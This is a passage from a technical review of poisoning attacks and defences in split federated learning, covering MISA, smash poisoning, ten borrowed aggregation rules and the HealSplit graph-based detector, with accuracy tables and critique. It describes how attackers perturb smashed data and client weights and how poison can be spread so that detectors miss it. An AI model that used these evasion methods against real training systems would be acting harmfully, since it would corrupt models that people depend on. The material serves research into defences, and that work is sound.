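In MISA, malicious clients can't edit the server part, but they can influence what it learns. They send somewhat wrong smashed data to the main server and somewhat wrong client parts to the fed server, trying in both cases to stay within the variation that honest clients show. The two halves of the global model drift, and the server part no longer suits the activations that the client part produces, which Wan and colleagues call misalignment.

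Wan and colleagues' attackers are weaker in one respect than the 2022 attackers because they do not know which aggregation rule the servers use. They control only their own training, data and messages. However, the attack on the client part relies on a comparison with the honest clients' parameters, and Wan and colleagues do not explain how the attackers would obtain them.

The experiments again used CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and 20 attackers. This time the clients' datasets differed, and the network was a small relative of VGG with five convolutional layers, cut at the third. Both servers aggregated with the same rule, each on its own half. Wan and colleagues then ran the two parts of the attack separately and together, and set the result beside the kind of attack that Khan and colleagues had used, which targets the client part and knows the rule. Apart from the first column of figures,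 the numbers are accuracy drops in points:

| Rule at both servers | Accuracy before the attack (%) | Smashed data only | Client part only | Both (MISA) | Client part, attack fitted to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 52.13 | 5.90 | 4.82 | 15.19 | 42.13 |
| Trimmed mean | 73.78 | 4.57 | 29.96 | 32.97 | 27.77 |
| Median | 72.79 | 5.56 | 22.66 | 37.86 | 30.78 |

MISA did more harm than the fitted attack under trimmed mean and median, even though it requires no knowledge of the aggregation rule. Three simpler attacks did much less harm. Label flipping caused a drop of about 7 points under every rule, random noise a drop of 1 to 5 points, and the attack from *Fall of Empires*, the strongest of the three, a drop of at most 16 points.

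Wan and colleagues were surprised that the joint attack usually did more damage than its two parts added together, and they take this as evidence of misalignment. Under the median, the joint attack did 37.86 points of damage, over nine more than the parts' total of 28.22. Under Krum, it did about four and a half points more than the parts combined. Under trimmed mean, it did less, 32.97 points compared with 34.53. Wan and colleagues give percentages for the median and Krum, which fit their claim, but leave out trimmed mean, which does not.

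Adding the accuracy losses from two separate attacks gives only a rough estimate of their combined effect, because accuracy can't fall much below random guessing. Two severe attacks may therefore cause a smaller loss together than the sum of their separate losses, even if they reinforce each other. The results also include no measure of variation between runs, which matters more for a gap of one or four points than for a gap of nine. The case for misalignment is good under the median and uncertain under the other two rules.

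Later results make it harder to generalise, because adding a second attack evidently doesn't always make the first one more damaging. In one of Xie and colleagues' MNIST tests on SplitFed, a model trained with trimmed mean reached 38.31% accuracy when the attackers altered only their client parts, and 65.68% when they also poisoned the smashed data. These attackers used different methods from MISA.

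In Wan and colleagues' tests, poisoning the smashed data alone lowered accuracy by only about five points under every aggregation rule. Under trimmed mean, most of the harm came from poisoning the client part of the model, which the 2022 attack had already targeted. Krum was the only rule under which poisoning the smashed data alone did slightly more damage than poisoning the client part alone.

### Why Krum looks both better and worse

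Krum had the smallest accuracy drop under MISA of the three rules, losing 15 points where the others lost 33 and 38. But the model trained with Krum started at 52.13%, more than 20 points below the other two before the attack. After MISA it stood at about 37%, between the median at 35% and trimmed mean at 41%, so a defender who chose Krum for its small drop would have had lower accuracy before the attack and about the same accuracy after it.

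Part of that loss comes from discarding 99 of the 100 updates, which is harmful when each client's data cover the classes unevenly. Another part may come from the two servers choosing different clients, a misalignment that the defence itself would cause. Wan and colleagues do not report how often the two choices differed, so how much this adds to the loss is unknown.

Krum did worst by far against the fitted attack, with accuracy falling 42.13 points to exactly 10%, the level of guessing. This is because Krum selects a single client's part, so an attacker it selects supplies the entire client part for that round, whereas an attacker who gets past trimmed mean or median still shares influence with the honest clients. MISA's malicious client parts are built to look no stranger than the strangest honest ones, so they avoid exclusion as outliers but are rarely the most central, as Krum requires.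 This probably explains why poisoning the client part alone lowered accuracy by only 4.82 points under Krum, though it is an inference from the design of the attack. The fitted attack depends on the attackers knowing the rule, which Wan and colleagues consider often unrealistic. But a defence that is safe only while attackers don't know about it is not worth much, so the 42.13-point drop deserves more weight than they give it.

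### What the rebuttal refutes

Wan and colleagues show that SplitFed with standard defences can lose a third or more of its accuracy points to attackers who don't know the defence, which refutes any general belief that SplitFed is safe. But they ran no federated baseline, so they don't show that SplitFed is as easy to poison as federated learning, where an attacker submits the whole vector and could disturb the lower and upper layers together without going through smashed data. Their figure of 37.86 points under the median isn't comparable to the 39.5 that Khan and colleagues measured for VGG11 in federated learning, because the networks, the data split and the attackers' knowledge all differ.

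The stronger objection to the fivefold figure is that the advantage almost disappears at the late cut, as the 2022 results already showed. Wan and colleagues found the same tendency when they moved their cut through the first four convolutional layers. Every attack they tried did more harm as the client part grew, and MISA did the most harm at each position. The two studies support the limited conclusion that cutting the model leaves the client fewer parameters to falsify, but the client can still influence the server's layers indirectly through the smashed data.

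In their tests, unlike in the FEMNIST experiment, all the attacks did more damage as the clients' datasets grew less alike. MISA lowered accuracy by about 20 points even when the datasets were almost uniform.

A later study, which used no defence, also found that deeper cuts are more dangerous. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla (2025), in *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in Split Federated Learning*, flipped labels in a network that classifies heartbeats from electrocardiograms. With one of the five clients malicious, accuracy fell by 1.9 points when the client part had two layers and by 13.9 when it had three. With two malicious clients, it fell by 55 and 62 points respectively.

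Zahir-Ismail and Shukla, like Khan and colleagues, reason that more layers give the attacker more to manipulate. This is less convincing for label flipping, because the attacker doesn't edit any parameters. If the main server keeps a separate server part for each client, and both servers average at the same moments, a client's training has the same result wherever the cut falls, so flipped labels should do equal harm at every depth. The difference they observed must come from some departure from that scheme, or from chance in a very small federation.

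Other researchers have since built on the combined approach. *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2024) pairs poisoned smashed data with each of three older methods: altering training data, labels or parameters. Across four datasets, most of these attacks either disrupted models that had already converged or kept accuracy down after the attackers had stopped. Suitable defences reduced the harm but did not remove it. In a 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues class MISA as a hybrid attack and contrast it with label flipping, which researchers mostly carried over from federated learning without using anything specific to the split.

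### A detector with both halves in view

Neither Khan and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues tested a defence that considers both halves of a client's contribution together. Khan and colleagues applied the rule only at the fed server, while Wan and colleagues had each server apply it separately. Pooling the two halves would not change the result of trimmed mean or median, but it could change the result of Krum.

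Suppose one honest client has a squared distance from the rest of 9 in its client part and 1 in its server part, and another has 1 and 9. An attacker with 8 in each part is less extreme than the most extreme honest client at either server, but its total is 16 and each honest client's is 10, so a server with the combined figures would rank it last. MISA's attackers try to stay inside the honest range on each side, so combined figures might expose them. This advantage depends on the honest extremes falling on different clients. A hospital with unusual patients may well have a squared distance of 9 in both parts, and its total of 18 would then exceed the attacker's 16.

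## Ten federated-learning defences tested against poisoned smashed data

Between them, Khan and colleagues and Wan and colleagues tested three aggregation rules in SplitFed. Xie and Lyu's *HealSplit* tests ten federated-learning defences against seven attack settings, four of which involve poisoned smashed data. Most of the scores are poor. Xie and Lyu attribute this to the missing model updates, but several of their results fit that explanation poorly.

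### Smash poisoning

The attack on smashed data got its name, smash poisoning, from Xiaodong Wu and colleagues in *Evaluating Security and Robustness for Split Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker uses gradients from earlier rounds to push its smashed data in the direction that raises the loss. In outline,

$$z' = z + \varepsilon\,\tilde{g},$$

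where $z$ is the honest smashed data, $\tilde{g}$ is an estimate of $\partial L/\partial z$ built from gradients the server returned earlier, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the push. The attacker has to rely on old gradients because the gradient for a batch arrives only after the client has sent that batch. It needs nothing that an honest client doesn't also receive.

Wu and colleagues tested federated-learning defences, which reduced the harm without removing it, and designed a filter that removes malicious smashed data. They single out weight poisoning, with or without smash poisoning, and label poisoning combined with smash poisoning as especially disruptive or lasting, but don't include smash poisoning alone among their examples. They also found that changing the number of clients, the size of the bottleneck at the cut or the type of split can make SplitFed more robust.

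Zahir-Ismail and Shukla suggest several defences against their label-flipping attacks but test none of them. The main server could look for clients whose activations lie far from the rest, or it could compress the activations to a few dimensions, cluster them and discard clients that fall outside the cluster. Although the main server has only part of the model, Zahir-Ismail and Shukla don't think this rules out older defences, since the fed server can still run robust aggregation.

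### Nine defences and plain averaging

Xie and Lyu trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on MNIST with ten clients, two of them malicious, and IID data. One of their "ten state-of-the-art defenses" is FedAvg, which is plain averaging and no defence at all. It is useful all the same, because it shows what each attack does when nobody resists. Krum, trimmed mean, median and FLTrust work as described earlier. The other five also come from federated learning:

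- **Bulyan** applies Krum repeatedly to pick a set of updates, then averages the values nearest the median for each parameter.
- **SparseFed** limits the length of every update, adds the updates together and changes only the parameters with the largest totals.
- **DnC** finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards those that lie farthest out along it.
- **FedDMC** compresses the updates to a few dimensions, clusters them to find malicious clients, and pools repeated detections to correct errors.
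- **ShieldFL** compares encrypted updates by the angle between them and reduces the influence of those that point in an unusual direction.

In data poisoning, the attackers perturb their images but leave the labels unchanged. In weight poisoning, they alter the client part of the model before the fed server aggregates it. Smash poisoning adds a perturbation to the smashed data. Label poisoning shifts the labels by a fixed amount. With a shift of one, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The remaining three settings combine smash poisoning with data, weight or label poisoning, and none of the seven is a backdoor attack.

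The table gives test accuracy in per cent for five of the seven settings.

| Method | No attack | Data | Weights | Smashed data | Labels | Weights and smashed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.90 | 10.12 | 44.74 | 96.90 | 79.23 | 68.22 |
| Trimmed mean | 97.61 | 11.12 | 64.82 | 94.88 | 79.71 | 70.31 |
| Median | 93.84 | 46.42 | 62.90 | 68.57 | 80.44 | 46.64 |
| SparseFed | 96.65 | 9.51 | 13.23 | 20.06 | 74.50 | 75.24 |
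| Krum | 96.66 | 76.77 | 15.91 | 71.62 | 82.95 | 76.20 |
| Bulyan | 96.85 | 10.64 | 21.90 | 96.82 | 77.26 | 73.00 |
| FLTrust | 96.52 | 76.48 | 48.70 | 94.42 | 55.56 | 11.33 |
| DnC | 97.27 | 80.58 | 82.18 | 95.33 | 80.43 | 78.82 |
| FedDMC | 92.48 | 75.80 | 31.96 | 90.79 | 62.53 | 30.42 |
| ShieldFL | 97.58 | 83.73 | 84.24 | 96.35 | 78.18 | 75.16 |

HealSplit itself stayed above 92% in every setting.

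### Checking the explanation against the scores

If the missing updates were the main reason for the poor scores, the rules should do best against tampering with something the aggregating server receives in full, and worst against tampering it can't inspect.

The fed server has better evidence of weight poisoning than of any other attack, because the attackers send it the client part they altered and it can compare that part with everyone else's. Yet Krum, Bulyan and SparseFed ended with between 13% and 22% accuracy, well below the 44.74% for plain averaging, which is itself a rough figure with a spread of nearly 20 points either way. DnC and ShieldFL kept more than 80%. All of these methods worked within the same split, so the split itself cannot explain the 68-point gap between Krum and ShieldFL.

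Plain averaging scored 96.90% with and without smash poisoning, although the attack bypasses the fed server and the explanation therefore predicts losses. Six of the nine defences lost less than three points, but median and Krum each lost about 25, and SparseFed lost 77. Those three defences caused the damage, or at least failed to prevent it, since plain averaging lost nothing. Krum may have selected a malicious client, which would then supply the whole update instead of a tenth of it. It might have selected better with complete updates, so missing information could still have contributed to the losses, but it can't fully explain them.

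The 96.90% does not show that the smashed data are a safe channel. A client that poisons its smashed data directly could send the main server the same smashed data and labels as a client that poisons its images. Poisoned images reduced plain averaging to 10.12%, the level of guessing. So either nearly all of that damage went through the client part, or the perturbation that Xie and Lyu added to the smashed data was much weaker than it could have been. Their list of settings does not include the perturbation's size.

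Five of the nine defences helped a lot against data poisoning. Krum, FLTrust, FedDMC, DnC and ShieldFL all scored between 75% and 84%. Each still scored at least 13 points lower than it did without an attack, and some of that loss may come from the cut. But even if these defences had less information in SplitFed, they had enough to prevent most of the damage.

Label poisoning produced the opposite result. The best defence, Krum, beat plain averaging by less than four points, while FLTrust did worse than averaging by 24 points and FedDMC by 17. The missing half of the model could plausibly explain FLTrust's result, because neither SplitFed server can compute the reference update alone. Xie and Lyu don't describe how they obtained it. But a poor reference would probably also have hurt FLTrust against poisoned images, where it was one of the better defences.

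The damage from label poisoning also depends heavily on the setup. Zahir-Ismail and Shukla too used MNIST with ten clients and plain averaging, and two clients were malicious in the milder version of their test. Giving all of the malicious clients' examples the same label lowered accuracy by about half a point with the earlier of their two cuts and one point with the later. With plain averaging, Xie and Lyu's label shift lowered accuracy by nearly 18 points. The two studies used different networks and false labels, and a score under label poisoning doesn't carry over from one study to another.

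### Two attacks that do less harm than one

The results for combined attacks are even harder to explain by the information available to the defences. Under Krum, accuracy was 15.91% when the attackers poisoned only the weights of their client parts and 76.20% when they also poisoned the smashed data. With SparseFed, accuracy was 13.23% and 20.06% under the two attacks separately, but 75.24% under both together. Bulyan, trimmed mean and plain averaging also did better against the combined attack than against weight poisoning alone.

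The weight attack probably became weaker when combined with poisoned smashed data, through some detail of how the two attacks run together. Poisoned smashed data could also make a malicious client part look more unusual and so easier to exclude, but this can't be the general explanation. Plain averaging excludes nobody, and its accuracy still rose from 44.74% to 68.22%. An attacker who can run both attacks could choose to run only one, so these combined attacks are not the worst that the same clients could do.

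Other methods failed when the two attacks were combined. ShieldFL kept 96.35% under smash poisoning and 78.18% under label poisoning, but only 12.97% under both. FedDMC fell to 11.51% under both. Wan and colleagues attributed a similar effect in their own attack to a mismatch between the two halves of the model, but Xie and Lyu do not explain why adding a second attack sometimes makes a defence fail and sometimes makes it recover.

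### Settings that may have handicapped the rules

Some of the defences may have failed partly because of how they were configured. Xie and Lyu list a parameter of 10 for both Krum and trimmed mean. This can't be a count, because with ten clients trimmed mean can't drop ten values from each end, and Krum can compare each client with at most nine others. If it is a percentage, like the malicious share of 20 in the same list, then trimmed mean dropped one value from each end while two clients were attacking. Khan and colleagues had set the number dropped from each end equal to the number of attackers. Trimming too little would help explain why trimmed mean reached only 11.12% under data poisoning, one point more than no defence.

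Bulyan's guarantee requires at least $4f + 3$ clients when $f$ are malicious. The experiment had two attackers, so it needed eleven clients, but it had only ten. A rule may still work outside its guarantee, as Krum did in the aircraft-engine experiment, but a failure outside the guarantee is weak evidence about split learning.

Xie and Lyu also don't say whether each rule replaced the default averaging at one server or at both, whereas Wan and colleagues state that they used the same rule at both. The difference matters for any claim about visibility. If a rule ran only at the fed server, poisoned labels would still reach the server part through a plain average, and most rules should then score about as well as averaging under label poisoning. Seven of the nine score within five points of averaging. But the same result could arise if the rules ran at both servers and failed to separate mislabelled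 updates from honest ones.

### The same attacks with 100 clients

Xie and Lyu later returned to the question with Huang. In *TOFD*, Xie and colleagues reran every one of these methods except FedDMC under the same seven combinations of attack, again on MNIST with ResNet-18 and 20% of clients malicious. This time there were 100 clients instead of ten, 300 training epochs instead of 100, and batches of 128 examples instead of 64. These are the accuracies with uniform data, beside the earlier ones:

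| Method | Data, 10 clients | Data, 100 clients | Weights, 10 clients | Weights, 100 clients | Smashed data, 10 clients | Smashed data, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 10.12 | 10.73 | 44.74 | 18.56 | 96.90 | 91.87 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.12 | 10.28 | 64.82 | 38.31 | 94.88 | 92.59 |
| Median | 46.42 | 88.85 | 62.90 | 89.34 | 68.57 | 75.13 |
| Krum | 76.77 | 91.96 | 15.91 | 91.83 | 71.62 | 77.91 |
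| FLTrust | 76.48 | 11.01 | 48.70 | 71.59 | 94.42 | 30.09 |
| DnC | 80.58 | 11.48 | 82.18 | 91.04 | 95.33 | 79.04 |
| ShieldFL | 83.73 | 11.29 | 84.24 | 92.93 | 96.35 | 69.10 |

FLTrust, DnC and ShieldFL now scored about 11%, no better than averaging. These are the three defences that depend on comparing directions or trust scores and did well against poisoned images with ten clients. The median nearly doubled its score. Krum, one of the worst methods against weight poisoning in the first table, reached 91.83%. Even HealSplit fell under label poisoning, from 96.72% to 67.17%.

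The servers in both experiments receive the same kind of evidence about each client, so the same rule can work or fail depending on other features of the set-up. The number of clients is probably one of them. Wu and colleagues found that it affects robustness, and in a separate test by Xie and Lyu, DnC's accuracy fell considerably as clients were added. Neither paper reports such a test for the other old rules, and the two tables also differ in training length and batch size. Even so, comparing the tables gives much better evidence against the simple explanation than any single row of the first one.

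Trimmed mean looks misconfigured here too. Its result approaches the median as it discards more values at each end, yet under data poisoning it scored 10.28% while the median scored 88.85%. That gap is hard to explain unless trimmed mean discarded too few values. If the setting of 10 carried over, it would have dropped ten values at each end with 20 attackers present. Xie and colleagues don't report how many values it discarded, so this is a guess, but the trimmed-mean result alone makes robust aggregation look much less effective than the median result does.

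The odd result for combined attacks also recurred with 100 clients, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding smash poisoning to weight poisoning raised accuracy from 18.56% to 65.72% under plain averaging and from 18.89% to 66.98% under Bulyan. Krum no longer showed the effect, and its accuracy fell from 91.83% to 84.29%.

The old rules lost considerable accuracy as the number of attackers grew, but the decline was gradual. When attackers poisoned both their images and their smashed data, and the clients' datasets differed, Krum's accuracy fell from 85.09% with 5% of clients malicious to 70.02% with 25%, and the median's fell from 87.85% to 71.19%.

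Xie and colleagues have also changed their explanation in *TOFD*. They now say that borrowed defences do poorly because they don't use the split to stop poison early. That could be true even if the defences worked exactly as well in SplitFed as in federated learning.

### The missing federated run

Measuring how much protection is lost by splitting the network would require testing the same defences in ordinary federated learning, with the same network, clients and attacks, which neither paper does. Poisoned images and labels could be used unchanged. For weight poisoning, the attackers would have to alter only the layers that belong to the client part in SplitFed. Otherwise the federated attacker would have more parameters to falsify, as in Khan and colleagues' study. Smash poisoning has no direct equivalent, but a malicious client could perturb its activations at the same layer during its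 own training.

The SplitFed half of the experiment would need three versions, with each rule running at the fed server only, at the main server only, and at both. Trimmed mean and median can serve as a check, because running them at both servers should give the same result as running them on full updates if the starting model and the effect of the attacks are the same. Krum, DnC and ShieldFL compare whole vectors, so a difference between those two results could be a real effect of splitting the model.

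## HealSplit: finding poisoned samples by their neighbours

HealSplit, the defence that kept more than 92% accuracy under every attack in that ten-client test, runs on the main server and checks individual samples of smashed data instead of comparing updates. Xie and Lyu base it on the observation that poisoned samples lie close to one another and have few links to honest ones. They expect malicious clients to use similar attack patterns. For example, if two clients add the same perturbation to their activations, all their samples move in the same direction and end up close together.

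Earlier defences also used neighbours, but compared their labels. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* describes filters that remove a training example when its label differs from those of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) reports that such a filter caught nearly all the poison from two attacks and removed few clean images. HealSplit's graph ignores labels and uses only the samples' positions.

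### Building the graph

The server collects the smashed data $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each sample. It links two samples only if each is among the other's nearest neighbours, and gives the link the weight

$$W_{kj} = \exp\left(-\gamma \lVert z_k - z_j \rVert^2\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the median distance between samples in the graph. Close pairs get a weight near 1, distant pairs a weight near 0, and unlinked pairs 0.

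The mutual condition is important for separating small poisoned groups from honest samples. Every sample has $k$ nearest neighbours, however isolated it is, so a one-sided rule would link a poisoned sample to honest ones whenever its group had fewer than $k$ other members. The mutual rule keeps such a link only if the poisoned sample is also among the honest sample's $k$ nearest neighbours. According to *Optimal construction of k-nearest neighbor graphs for identifying noisy clusters* (2009), the points of a very dense cluster never have neighbours outside it, which rules out any mutual link to another cluster. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) likewise notes that mutual graphs tend not to connect regions of different density.

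### Scoring samples with PageRank

HealSplit then scores each sample with personalised PageRank, a variant of the method that Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine a walker on the graph. At each step it follows a link with probability $\alpha$, preferring links with higher weights, and otherwise jumps to a sample drawn from a fixed distribution $v$. A sample's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run. "Personalised" means that $v$ can favour some samples over others. The update is

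$$r_k \leftarrow \alpha \sum_{j \in N(k)} \frac{W_{kj}}{d_j}\, r_j + (1-\alpha)\, v_k,$$

where $N(k)$ contains the samples linked to $k$, and $d_j$ is the total weight of $j$'s links. The published formula omits $W_{kj}$ from the sum, but weighted PageRank normally includes it. The scores start at $1/(d_k + \epsilon)$, with a small constant $\epsilon$ to avoid division by zero, and the influence of this starting point fades as the steps repeat. HealSplit marks samples with low scores as poisoned.

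As an invented illustration, take six samples on a line. A, B, C and D are honest and lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, while P and Q are poisoned and lie at 4.9 and 5.4. With $k = 2$, Q lists D as a neighbour, but D's two nearest neighbours are C and P, so Q and D remain unlinked. Five links survive and form the chain A–B–C–D–P–Q. Their median length is 1, which gives a weight of 0.61 to the three honest links, 0.16 to D–P and 0.88 to P–Q. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the scores depend heavily on where the walker restarts:

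| Sample | Links | Score if restarts are equally likely everywhere | Score if restarts go only to A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | B | 0.116 | 0.256 |
| B, honest | A, C | 0.207 | 0.389 |
| C, honest | B, D | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| D, honest | C, P | 0.137 | 0.089 |
| P, poisoned | D, Q | 0.181 | 0.033 |
| Q, poisoned | P | 0.155 | 0.022 |

In the last column, the walker starts among honest samples and rarely crosses the weak link, so a threshold of 0.05 would separate the poisoned pair perfectly. With equally likely restarts, A, an honest sample at the edge, scores lowest. The poisoned pair scores slightly above average because the walker rarely leaves the pair once it restarts there, even though it rarely enters from outside.

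The same holds for any group with no links to the rest. Let $R$ be the sum of the group's scores and $V$ the share of restarts that land in it. Summing the update over the group gives $R = \alpha R + (1-\alpha)V$, so $R = V$. If restarts are equally likely to land on any sample, an isolated group therefore has the same average score as the other samples. It scores lower only if restarts favour samples outside the group, such as ones the server judged clean in an earlier round. Xie and Lyu do not define $v$, although the detector depends on it.

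The last step sets the threshold. The server places a small bell curve on each score and adds the curves together to estimate how densely the scores are spread. The threshold is

$$T = \min\left(\arg\min_r \hat f(r),\ Q_\rho\right),$$

where $\hat f$ is the density estimate and $Q_\rho$ is the score below which $\rho$ per cent of the samples fall. Taken literally, the density is lowest far outside the range of the scores, so the formula presumably refers to the valley between a low-scoring group and the main one. The second term caps the number of samples the server can mark. If 20% of the samples are poisoned and $\rho$ is 10, at least half of the poison gets through.

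HealSplit's users must choose $\alpha$, $\rho$ and the neighbour count for its graph, although Xie and Lyu say that the adaptive threshold removes the need for manual settings such as Krum's neighbour count. They give no values for these three settings.

### Replacing the marked samples

HealSplit replaces the samples it marks with substitute activations made by a generative adversarial network (GAN). The GAN's generator produces these activations, and its discriminator learns to tell them from the samples that passed detection. The generator improves until its output is hard to distinguish from those samples. It trains only on smashed data from the current round, and Xie and Lyu acknowledge that so little data may lead it to produce activations that don't match the intended class.

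A small network called the student therefore checks each substitute. HealSplit uses a substitute only if the student is confident about it and its label is consistent. The student learns partly by distillation, which means training it to imitate the output probabilities of other networks, known as teachers. It has two:

- The Vanilla Teacher provides a reference for clean data, so that the student can recognise valid activations.
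- The Anomaly-Influence Debiasing Teacher, or AD Teacher, learns to tell whether a sample is poisoned, which client sent it and which class it belongs to. It gives the student information about how poison relates to particular clients and classes.

HealSplit uses the gradient-similarity matrix to help train the AD Teacher. Each entry is the cosine between the gradients for two labels, such as "poisoned" and "client 1", or "poisoned" and "class 7". A high value means that learning one label pushes the network in a similar direction to learning the other. HealSplit combines these values with the anomaly scores and spreads the result across the samples with a calculation much like PageRank. This determines how much the client and class tasks count in the teacher's loss for each sample. The weighting is meant to strengthen relations that help identify poison and weaken those that obscure it.

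The student's attention to the teachers shifts during training. Whichever teacher it currently imitates less well gradually receives more weight, so that neither dominates.

The published losses don't fully match these descriptions. The Vanilla Teacher is meant to preserve the meaning of clean data, but its loss covers only poison identification. The student's own loss covers poison and client identity but not class, so the student can check labels only if it learns about classes from the AD Teacher.

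The server has no true list of poisoned samples, so the teachers learn from the detector's labels. If the detector marks an honest group as poisoned, the AD Teacher learns to associate that group's client and class with poison. If the detector misses a poisoned group, the GAN learns to produce similar activations and the student learns to accept them. The repair stage can correct some detection errors, but it can also repeat them.

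### Accuracy and ablation

On MNIST with ten clients, HealSplit's accuracy ranged from 92.44% under combined weight and smash poisoning to 96.86% under data poisoning. Without an attack, it reached 97.17%, about the same as plain averaging, so the substitutions did little harm to honest training.

Xie and Lyu also removed parts of the method under combined data and smash poisoning. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

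| Version | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HealSplit | 93.88 | 84.11 | 53.87 | 72.27 |
| Without Vanilla Teacher | 90.99 | 80.64 | 51.27 | 69.64 |
| Without AD Teacher | 87.34 | 75.17 | 46.40 | 63.20 |
| Without distillation | 74.38 | 69.65 | 42.75 | 59.61 |
| Without adversarial training | 92.74 | 82.59 | 51.55 | 70.40 |

Removing distillation lowered performance by 19.5 points on MNIST and by 11 to 15 points on the other datasets. On MNIST, this left HealSplit slightly below the best borrowed defences under the same attack, so most of its lead there depended on distillation. Xie and Lyu write that disabling the adversarial part "considerably weakens" the defence, but this lowered performance by only 1.1 to 2.3 points.

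The ablation includes no version without the graph, and none that deletes the marked samples instead of replacing them. It therefore can't show how much of the accuracy comes from finding the poison, or whether replacing marked samples with synthetic activations works better than deleting them.

About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a model that always answered "mole" would score about 67% on a test set with the same proportions. HealSplit's 72.27% is only about five points higher. Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on rare classes. The smallest class makes up just over 1% of the images, so a model that never recognised it would lose only about one point.

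### Attacks that leave the activations in place

HealSplit scored 96.72% against false labels and 95.99% against weight poisoning, although its graph should have trouble detecting both attacks. A false label doesn't change the sample's activation, so the sample's position stays the same in a graph that ignores labels. In weight poisoning, an attacker can send honest smashed data before altering its client part, and every client starts the next round from the same damaged client part, so the attacker's activations may not stand out in either round.

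The explanation may be that the attackers' activations did move. A client that trains on false labels for a whole round gradually changes its own layers, and therefore its later activations. An attacker that keeps using its altered client part also sends unusual activations. The student and teachers may also have made the server part more tolerant. Xie and Lyu do not test these possibilities or give numerical detection rates for each attack.

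The 100-client test by Xie and colleagues included HealSplit. The table sets those results beside the earlier ones, all for MNIST and in per cent:

| Attack | 10 clients, uniform data | 100 clients, uniform data | 100 clients, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 96.86 | 91.28 | 88.15 |
| Weights | 95.99 | 91.86 | 86.27 |
| Smashed data | 96.75 | 93.59 | 80.86 |
| Labels | 96.72 | 67.17 | 54.56 |
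| Data and smashed data | 93.88 | 80.34 | 75.11 |
| Weights and smashed data | 92.44 | 88.19 | 81.16 |
| Labels and smashed data | 93.88 | 49.53 | 36.14 |

HealSplit's large losses to other defences all involve false labels, as expected, because its graph ignores labels. Under label poisoning with uniform data, the much simpler Krum and median beat it by 23 and 16 points. Moving to 100 clients may have made the problem worse. Each client then has about 600 training pictures instead of 6,000, and the batches are also larger, so an attacker takes about five training steps per pass through its data before aggregation, instead of more than ninety. Its layers have less time to drift, so its activations stay closer to the honest ones. This would explain the pattern, but it is a guess.

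Xie and colleagues were promoting a successor, so they had a reason to show HealSplit's limits, but two of them also worked on the original and are unlikely to have misunderstood the method. They measured the detection rate, which is the share of malicious samples that a defence marks. HealSplit's rate was lower than the successor's at every level of difference between client datasets, and the gap widened as the datasets grew less alike. This measure ignores honest samples marked by mistake, so a detector that marked everything would get a perfect score.

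HealSplit's lead over the median also shrank when clients' datasets differed and attackers poisoned both images and smashed data. HealSplit scored 89.79% with 5% of clients malicious and 73.79% with 25%, two to three points above the median both times.

Xie and colleagues also object to the computation needed to inspect every sample and train a generative model. If the server compares one batch from each client, there are about 204,000 pairs of samples with ten clients and batches of 64, and nearly 82 million with a hundred clients and batches of 128. Faster search methods can avoid calculating every distance.

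### Rare honest classes and scattered poison

A small, tight group with few outside links can be benign. Similar scans from a hospital that treats a rare disease would form a dense group, and the mutual rule would cut its links to the rest just as it would for poison. If the restarts favour samples already considered clean, the group gets low scores. The repair stage would then make the mistake worse, because the GAN trains only on samples that passed detection and so has no examples of the disease to make substitutes from. Xie and Lyu report accuracy above 85% on MNIST as client datasets became less alike, but such an average can stay high even when a small class is lost.

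Whether scattered poison escapes detection depends on where the samples lie. A lone sample far from all others has no mutual links, so its score falls to $(1-\alpha)v_k$, the lowest possible for its restart probability. Poison spread among honest samples gains honest neighbours and gets ordinary scores. An attacker can therefore try to keep poisoned samples from being isolated or forming a separate cluster.

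Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, placed poisoned points near one another so that each had close neighbours and looked normal to some older anomaly detectors. HealSplit treats such a cluster as suspicious if it is isolated. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) points out that attackers can craft poison to evade filters that expect it to lie far from clean data.

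*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (Qi and colleagues, 2022) confirms that poisoned and clean samples separate in the feature space under many existing backdoor attacks, which supports the observation behind HealSplit. It then presents attacks that weaken the link between trigger and target class during training and use more varied triggers. These attacks reduced the separation and defeated defences that relied on it. They did not target SplitFed, and HealSplit's own tests include no backdoor, so HealSplit's performance against these attacks is unknown.

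Xie and Lyu tested one adaptive attack, in which the attacker shaped its smashed data so that their anomaly scores resembled those of clean samples. Poisoned samples that passed detection were then used to train the GAN and the student. Accuracy dropped noticeably, though they report that HealSplit still outperformed the strongest existing defences on several datasets. They plot the results without stating the size of the drop, and they don't explain how an attacker could estimate scores that depend on other clients' samples. The test confirms that fooling the detector also damages the repair stage, but they didn't test other ways of hiding poison.

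They also call HealSplit "attack-agnostic" and say it avoids fixed assumptions. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every backdoor detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack, because the task is otherwise ill-defined. HealSplit doesn't require knowing which channel an attacker will use, but it does assume that poison leaves a recognisable pattern in the graph. Its repair stage also assumes that the server holds labels. In U-shaped split learning, where clients keep the labels, the server could still build the graph, but it couldn't train the class task or check that a substitute fits its label.

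### Theorem 1

Xie and Lyu support the method with a theorem about variance in the gradients of the server part. This variance measures how far individual clients' gradients lie from the overall gradient. Let client $n$ have $m_n$ clean and $\hat m_n$ poisoned samples, and let $M$ and $\hat M$ be the totals over all clients. The theorem requires

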